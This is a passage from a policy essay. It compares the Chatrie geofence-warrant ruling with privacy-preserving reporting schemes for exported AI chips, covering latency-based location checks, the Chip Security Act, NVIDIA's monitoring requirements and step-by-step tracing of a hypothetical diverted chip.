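The government had mainly argued that a short record needs no special protection. It said that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why someone went there, and it cited a 1983 case in which the Court allowed the police to follow a car for hours using a radio beeper. Justice Alito agreed in his dissent. He argued that two hours of data can't reveal the whole of someone's movements, and that the police had asked only whether Chatrie was near a credit union, a public place, and where he went in the hours immediately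 before and after. Chatrie had also chosen to turn Location History on, while about two-thirds of Google's account holders had not. Justice Barrett, who did not object to Carpenter, joined this part of the dissent.

Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private, however short. She added that the Court had never required an intrusion to reach a certain size before the Fourth Amendment applied. In its leading wiretap case, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. She also thought any time limit would be unworkable. If the police could have six hours of data without a warrant, it would be unclear whether they could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

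For chip reports, her most useful argument is that the police could choose their two hours afterwards, from a nearly complete record of where people had been. In her view, the short extract was therefore convenient for the government but did little to limit its power. The same is true of an authority that can open any of 30 million reports, even if it opens only one, and of a manager that can calculate tokens for any period.

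Under the ruling, no record is too short to count, but two hours of data are not equivalent to 127 days. A judge who issues a warrant must still consider how large an area and how long a period it covers. The mosaic theory matters here because a request for months of movement needs a stronger justification than a request for an hour.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should violate someone's privacy when a police officer could follow the same person for as long without a warrant. He preferred to treat the data as Chatrie's property, since Google called it the user's information in its terms and let him edit, export or delete it. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* argues that his opinion may matter more in the long run than the majority's.

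### Many people for an hour, or one person for months

The Chatrie warrant could have produced at most 840 location points, at one record every two minutes. The first step allowed for 30 from each of 19 phones, and the second added up to 30 more from each of nine. In Carpenter, the FBI received about 15 times as many points, all about one man. A search by place and time covers more people than a search by person but reveals much less about each of them.

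Suppose the suspicious report of day 800 came from a region with 50 of the 10,000 chips. If the authority opened every report from that region on that day, it would identify 50 chips but see only 150 reports. (Message-dependent opening has a similar effect when many chips sign the same dated statement.) If it instead traced K back from the end of day 800, it would see 2,400 reports from one chip.

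However, the two kinds of search affect chip owners differently from phone owners. Nineteen phones probably have 19 owners, but 50 chips in one region may all be in the same company's data centre, so a search by place might expose only that company. Tracing K exposes two companies, and most of the 2,400 reports are the first owner's. An authority that wanted to spare bystanders might therefore choose to search by place for chips, even if it would search by person for phones.

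A chip authority could also copy the order in which Google's procedure releases information. In Chatrie, the police saw the phones' movements first and received names only for the phones that still interested them. An investigator who opens a chip report instead learns which chip sent it before seeing the chip's history.

This could be done with chips by having one office hold the keys and another investigate. The keyholder would open the report from day 800 in private and give the investigators K's daily tokens for days 781 to 800, without K's name, so that they could read 60 reports. If these suggested a network fault, the investigators could drop the matter without learning which chip it was, unless the reports themselves revealed the operator.

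The keyholder would need firmer rules than Google had. Google had no fixed standard for how far the police had to narrow the list, and the warrant gave no criteria for choosing the nine users or the three. Justice Jackson thought at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional because the police never had to persuade a judge that they had grounds to look more closely at those particular people. For K, her reasoning would mean one approval for the 20-day history and another for the name.

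### When the archive moved onto the phones

In July 2025, Google stopped keeping Location History on its own servers and now stores it, encrypted, on users' devices. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that Google deleted the old central records or moved them to the devices, and that it has told the Supreme Court it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Justice Alito therefore called the procedure in Chatrie obsolete. But the majority's ruling also covers tower records, which phone companies keep for themselves.

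The change prevents searches by place much more effectively than searches by person. The police can still get a warrant for a suspect's phone and look for the location history there. But they can't ask Google which phones were near a credit union, because the location records are now stored on millions of separate devices, whose owners the police would have to identify first.

Verifiers could achieve something similar by checking each chip report when it arrives, keeping the few that look suspicious, and leaving the rest with the operators. Verifier 2 would still have the report from day 800. The authority could use an opening key to find out that K sent it, then ask K's current owner for more. It would no longer find the first owner's 1,800 reports in the verifiers' archives, though the first owner might still have copies. But a guilty operator could destroy its own records, and nobody could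 later search for a pattern that had seemed harmless at the time.

### Companies that agreed to report

These rulings would protect chip operators less than phone users. The Fourth Amendment restrains the US government, so it wouldn't stop a customer or a private verifier from studying the reports sent to them. Any limits on a treaty body would need to be written into the treaty.

Even against the US government, a company might have a weak claim. Justice Alito mentioned an earlier ruling that allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, and lawmakers might put AI data centres in the same category. An operator might also have agreed to reporting as a condition of buying the chips or getting a licence. The majority in Chatrie doubted that phone users had really agreed to share their movements, partly because Google's prompts didn't tell them how often or how precisely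 it would record their location. A company with 4,000 chips and a legal department would find it harder to claim it didn't know, if its contract set out what each chip reports and when.

The company could answer that it had little choice. If every advanced chip comes with the same reporting condition, an AI developer can't avoid it without leaving the business, much as people can't avoid tower records without giving up their phones. The company could also say that it agreed to anonymous reports, not to a permanent history with its name on it. Justice Gorsuch's property argument would help the company less, because a verifier couldn't rely on reports that the operator was free to edit.

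Justice Alito noted that Chatrie couldn't object to the search on behalf of other people, even though the circle included a church. If a court applied the same rule in a case against the second owner of chip K, that owner couldn't challenge the trace for exposing the first owner's 1,800 reports. The first owner might not know about the case, so the rules for tracing would have to protect its reports from the start.

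## A diverted AI chip: what one report and a full history would show

The most discussed reason to collect reports from AI chips is to catch smugglers. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers get around these limits by having someone buy the chips lawfully and pass them on, which export officials call diversion. As Ansari points out, the export rules rely on officials being able to detect diversion through third countries and check who uses a chip after its sale, but give them no way to do either.

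The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes two prosecutions. In one, the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. In the other, which the Justice Department announced in March 2026, two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send 600 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is about $283,000 each, far more than a single GPU costs, so the 600 may be servers holding several chips each.

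Dummy servers can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels. They would have more trouble fooling a verifier that requires signed reports, because a dummy doesn't have the missing chip's key. The dummy would have to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for the answer.

### What the reply time proves

In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explain how to use that delay against smugglers. They advise against relying on GPS alone, since anyone can fake its signals with equipment that costs about $200. But no signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server limits how far away it can be.

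Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km from the server for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Tokyo within 6 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 km away. Even over a radio link, where signals travel at the full speed of light, it couldn't be more than 900 km away, and no part of China is that close to Tokyo.

To enforce export controls, a verifier only has to confirm that a chip is not in a restricted country. This is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere, and IAPS treats the two as separate problems. IAPS thinks software alone could do the first, and that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

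A slow reply proves little on its own, so IAPS suggests comparing each chip's reply time with its earlier ones. If the reply time has been steady for months and then suddenly changes, someone may have moved the chip, although a change in the data centre's connection could also be the cause.

That comparison doesn't work with anonymous reports that nobody can link. Anonymity is a bigger problem if the chip stops reporting. IAPS lists such chips as suspicious, and a smuggler's simplest precaution is to stop the chip from reporting. Verifier 2 would then have no suspicious report to open. To find the missing chip, the authority could open the other chips' 9,999 reports from one day, but that would identify every compliant chip in the group. A monthly roll call, in which each chip sends only its identity, would reveal less. This is an inference from how the schemes work, but any anonymous system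 meant to stop smuggling would need something like it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on exported chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. At a hearing the same day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

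The Act has gone through several versions. In June, Huizenga offered one of them, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the House's defence bill. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism", such as timed replies or periodic audits, for exported AI chips. The text doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

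Under the same text, the Secretary "may" keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, but doesn't have to. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips could be required to supply the information. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the record was also optional in the version a House committee passed in March, and argues that it should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking compliance with a treaty later. Rehman also objects that periodic inspections would give a guilty company time to move things before the inspectors arrive.

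The duty to report trouble has become weaker too. The original 2025 Senate bill required companies to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. The March version told the Secretary to write a rule requiring reports whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. In Huizenga's version, the rule "may include" such a requirement. It would allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, so that one slow reply wouldn't immediately trigger a report to the government.

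Representative Foster plans to go further with a bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America. Under the bill, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. If that check identifies the chip, keeping later reports anonymous would offer less protection.

### NVIDIA's own requirement

On November 30, without waiting for the law to require it, NVIDIA said that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are cloud companies that buy NVIDIA's chips and rent out the computing power. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses reply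 times and other server data to assess whether chips are where they should be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that NVIDIA gave no start date and that CSET puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that NVIDIA also requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips. NVIDIA can therefore compare the movements of a neocloud's chips with the names of the customers renting them, without opening a chip's report or tracing its history.

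### Whom an inquiry into K would expose

The Chip Security Act would not set up an anonymous system, so this inquiry is hypothetical. The second owner's export licence names a data centre 200 km from verifier 2's server. K normally responds in 3 milliseconds, but on day 800 it takes 38 milliseconds.

Opening that report identifies K. NVIDIA's sales records would then lead to K's innocent first owner. An up-to-date government record would lead directly to the second owner. Without one, investigators have to follow invoices from company to company, and each reseller may have to show them its customer list. A chip can be sold many times. Ukrainian investigators found NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices, inside a Russian cruise missile in August 2026. NVIDIA said of the Jetson computers in Russian weapons that it didn't sell them in Russia but that they were available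 in resale markets, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). Identifying a Jetson's first buyer wouldn't reveal much about who sent it to Russia.

K's earlier reports could show when it left its licensed site and where it went. They also describe what the first owner did with it. If either owner was a cloud company, the activity reports also describe its tenants' work, even that of a tenant that rented K for a week in a licensed data centre and had nothing to do with the smuggling.

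The tenants would be safer if K used one secret for location reports and another for activity reports. An authority that wanted to know where K had been could then release tokens for only the location reports. None of the schemes for periods requires separate secrets, but chips could join two groups, one for each kind of report, and use the same scheme in both.

Later reports could show where K is now, so they may be the most useful evidence if the authority wants to recover the chip or find the rest of the shipment. They can't expose the first owner, but they can expose someone who bought K in good faith after day 800, along with that buyer's tenants. A smuggler who hears about the inquiry can stop the reports by switching K off, so the authority would want to keep the trace secret for a while. That secrecy is a reason to have someone independent approve the trace.

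### Stopping at the sale

At the end of day 800, a trace of K's whole history covers 2,400 reports across the three verifiers. A trace that goes back only to the sale covers 600 of these, all from the second owner.

Stopping at the recorded sale date is risky because the buyer and seller choose that date. If the first owner had sent K abroad on day 590 and then invented a sale to a shell company on day 600, a rule against looking further back would protect the smuggler.

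The authority can check for this with far fewer than 1,800 reports. It needs only the first owner's three reports from day 600, the last day before the sale. If K was still at the first owner's site that day, the first owner probably didn't send it abroad, and that owner's other reports can stay anonymous.

### Widening the search one step at a time

The same idea works for the whole inquiry. With daily tokens that cover only the days the authority chooses, each step can depend on what the last one showed:

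| Step | Reason to take it | K's reports seen so far | From the first owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open verifier 2's report of day 800 | The reply was slow | 1 | 0 |
| See verifier 2's reports from days 794–800 | K's licence puts it near the server | 7 | 0 |
| See the other two verifiers' reports from that week | K was slow all week | 21 | 0 |
| Search days 601–793 for the day K left | K was already abroad on day 794 | Up to 45 | 0 |
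| See the reports from day 600 | K was already abroad on day 601 | Up to 48 | 3 |
| Search days 1–599 for the day K left | K was already abroad on day 600 | Up to 78 | Up to 33 |

The second step may end the inquiry. If K answered in 3 milliseconds on the other six days, the slow reply was probably network trouble. The authority would have seen seven reports. If the keyholder had withheld K's name, as in the arrangement modelled on the Chatrie warrant, the investigators wouldn't know which chip the reports came from.

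A trace limited to verifier 2 can show only that K no longer answers its server quickly. But if K has been answering verifier 3's server in another country in 5 milliseconds, K must be within about 500 km of that server. Verifier 3 would have had no reason to notice, since the replies are anonymous and other chips in the group work there lawfully. Adding the other verifiers' reports triples the number the authority sees, but it can prove roughly where K is when verifier 2's reports only suggest that K has left.

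The authority can find the day K left by repeatedly checking the middle day of the remaining range. If K was still at its licensed site that day, it left later, and if not, it left earlier. Each check halves the range, so eight checks are enough to search the 193 days from 601 to 793. At three reports a day, that is 24 reports instead of all 579. Searching the first owner's 599 remaining days the same way takes ten checks, or 30 reports.

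Even the widest inquiry in the table reveals only 78 of K's reports, while a full trace of the past reveals 2,400. The shortcut assumes that K left once and stayed away, so it could miss a month abroad in the middle of a year at home. A verifier could also mistake congestion on the chosen day for a move, although comparing all three verifiers' reply times makes that less likely. An investigator who thinks K has made several trips, or who wants to know what K was computing as well as where it was, will need more of the history.

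This kind of inquiry needs tokens for separate days, as in Sanders's scheme. Each step also needs its own approval, because the manager can still calculate every token.

If reports name the chip, as those from NVIDIA's GPUs do today, only policy could enforce the same steps, because whoever holds the archive can skip to the last step.

### Four hundred chips for one week

Even a complete history of K may not show whether it was used in a large training run, which is what the authority cares about most. O'Gara and colleagues say that developers of the most advanced models typically use more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for training. One chip at full load could be doing almost anything, so the authority can detect a large training run only by looking at the reports of many chips.

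IAPS expects regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer or the same shipping company. A diverted shipment is such a group. If K was one of 400 chips that the first owner sold to the second on day 600, the authority could look at what all 400 were doing in the week of the suspicious report:

| Trace | Chips | Reports | From the first owner |
|---|---|---|---|
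| K's whole history, all three verifiers | 1 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| The shipment on days 794–800, verifier 2 | 400 | 2,800 | 0 |
| The shipment on days 794–800, all three verifiers | 400 | 8,400 | 0 |
| The shipment's whole history, all three verifiers | 400 | 1,200,000 | 720,000 |

Opening one week of the shipment's reports at verifier 2 involves slightly fewer reports than opening K's whole history, and the authority learns much more. If 380 of the 400 chips became slow on the same day as K, someone moved a shipment. If only K did, the cause may be a repair or a bad cable. Opening that week doesn't expose the first owner, who would lose the anonymity of 720,000 reports if the authority had 400 trapdoors with no time limit.

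The authority could start with a random sample of 40 of the 400 chips. If at least 40 of the 400 had moved, the sample would miss all of them at most about 1% of the time. The sampled chips send a total of 280 reports to verifier 2 in a week. The sample can't show exactly how many chips are missing, but the authority can use it to decide whether to check the rest.

A count that doesn't identify any chips might even be enough to show that some are missing. If chips used a basename that changed every week, as EPID allows, verifier 2 could count how many different chips had answered it that week. If 380 stopped answering at once, it would notice the drop without learning whose chips they were. This would help with chips that go silent, because 380 missing chips out of 10,000 are much easier to notice than one.

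Limiting the search to a week does little to protect the privacy of tenants who were renting the chips that week. Their activity reports could show which of them was training a large model, and reports from neighbouring chips together reveal more than K's would alone. Location reports are enough for a smuggling inquiry.

### When the chip never moves

Some breaches of the export rules can't be detected from a chip's location. Chinese companies have been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Faisal reports that a new Commerce Department rule restricting this took effect on November 19. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the scale US export rules use for chips, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

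K could stay in its licensed data centre for all 1,000 days and still be part of a violation. Even 3,000 perfect location reports wouldn't show it. The authority would need to know who rented K and hundreds of other chips at the same time. Chip reports can show that the chips worked together, but the customers' names are in the cloud company's rental records. One week of those records would expose fewer customers than the lists NVIDIA now collects.

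### Arguments for a full trace

An official may not suspect that a chip was diverted until a year after it left its lawful owner, perhaps when an informant comes forward or someone finds the chip in a seized server. A 30-day window around the date of suspicion would then miss the diversion. This is a reason to keep reports for a long time, so that the authority can open the report from the right week once it knows which week it needs, but it doesn't justify letting the authority see every week.

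Deterrence gives only limited support for tracing K back past its sale to the second owner. IAPS expects location checks to deter most would-be cheats, and the prospect of a trace that reaches suppliers and shipping companies should strengthen that effect. However, a trace back to the sale already covers everything the second owner did with K. Going back further adds only the first owner's history, which the second owner has little reason to protect. A full trace might make sellers choose their buyers more carefully, but a penalty for careless sales would do that more directly and wouldn't fall on a seller who had checked the buyer and been deceived.

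Missing sales records are the best reason for a wide trace. If nobody recorded when K changed hands, the authority doesn't know at what date to stop the trace. K's reports might show the handover, for example if its location and workload both changed on day 601, but somebody has to read the first owner's reports to find out.

The government record in the Chip Security Act would help here, so Rehman's case for making it compulsory also supports narrower traces. The record would need dates, but Huizenga's text mentions only each chip's location and current end-user. If officials overwrote the first owner's name on day 601, the record would show who to ask about day 800 but not how far back that company's responsibility goes. A dated list of owners would show both. The record should not include daily locations, because it names each chip and would then become the history that anonymous reports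 are supposed to prevent.

### Arguments for a narrow one

O'Gara and colleagues' worry about trade secrets applies especially to a company that has sold its chips. Its reports from before the sale could show when it trained its models and how much hardware it used, and it can't control what the buyer does with the chips. If misuse by the buyer could expose those reports, selling 400 old chips would put 720,000 of them at risk. A careful company might store or destroy the chips instead. Either would waste good hardware, and buyers who can't afford new chips would be affected first.

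Operators' willingness to take part matters too. IAPS presents location checks as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are, and stresses that the checks don't allow one-sided, invasive monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable checks could let manufacturers keep selling to countries that the United States might otherwise cut off for fear of smuggling. An honest operator in such a country therefore has a good reason to report, but less of one if a single slow reply can give a foreign government access to a chip's whole history.

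Some of those operators could buy chips elsewhere. Huizenga's version requires the Secretary to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are, and allows a waiver if the security requirements overburden American companies and enough foreign chips fall outside the rules to cause problems. Every operator that switches to chips without reports also leaves the authority with fewer reports to open.
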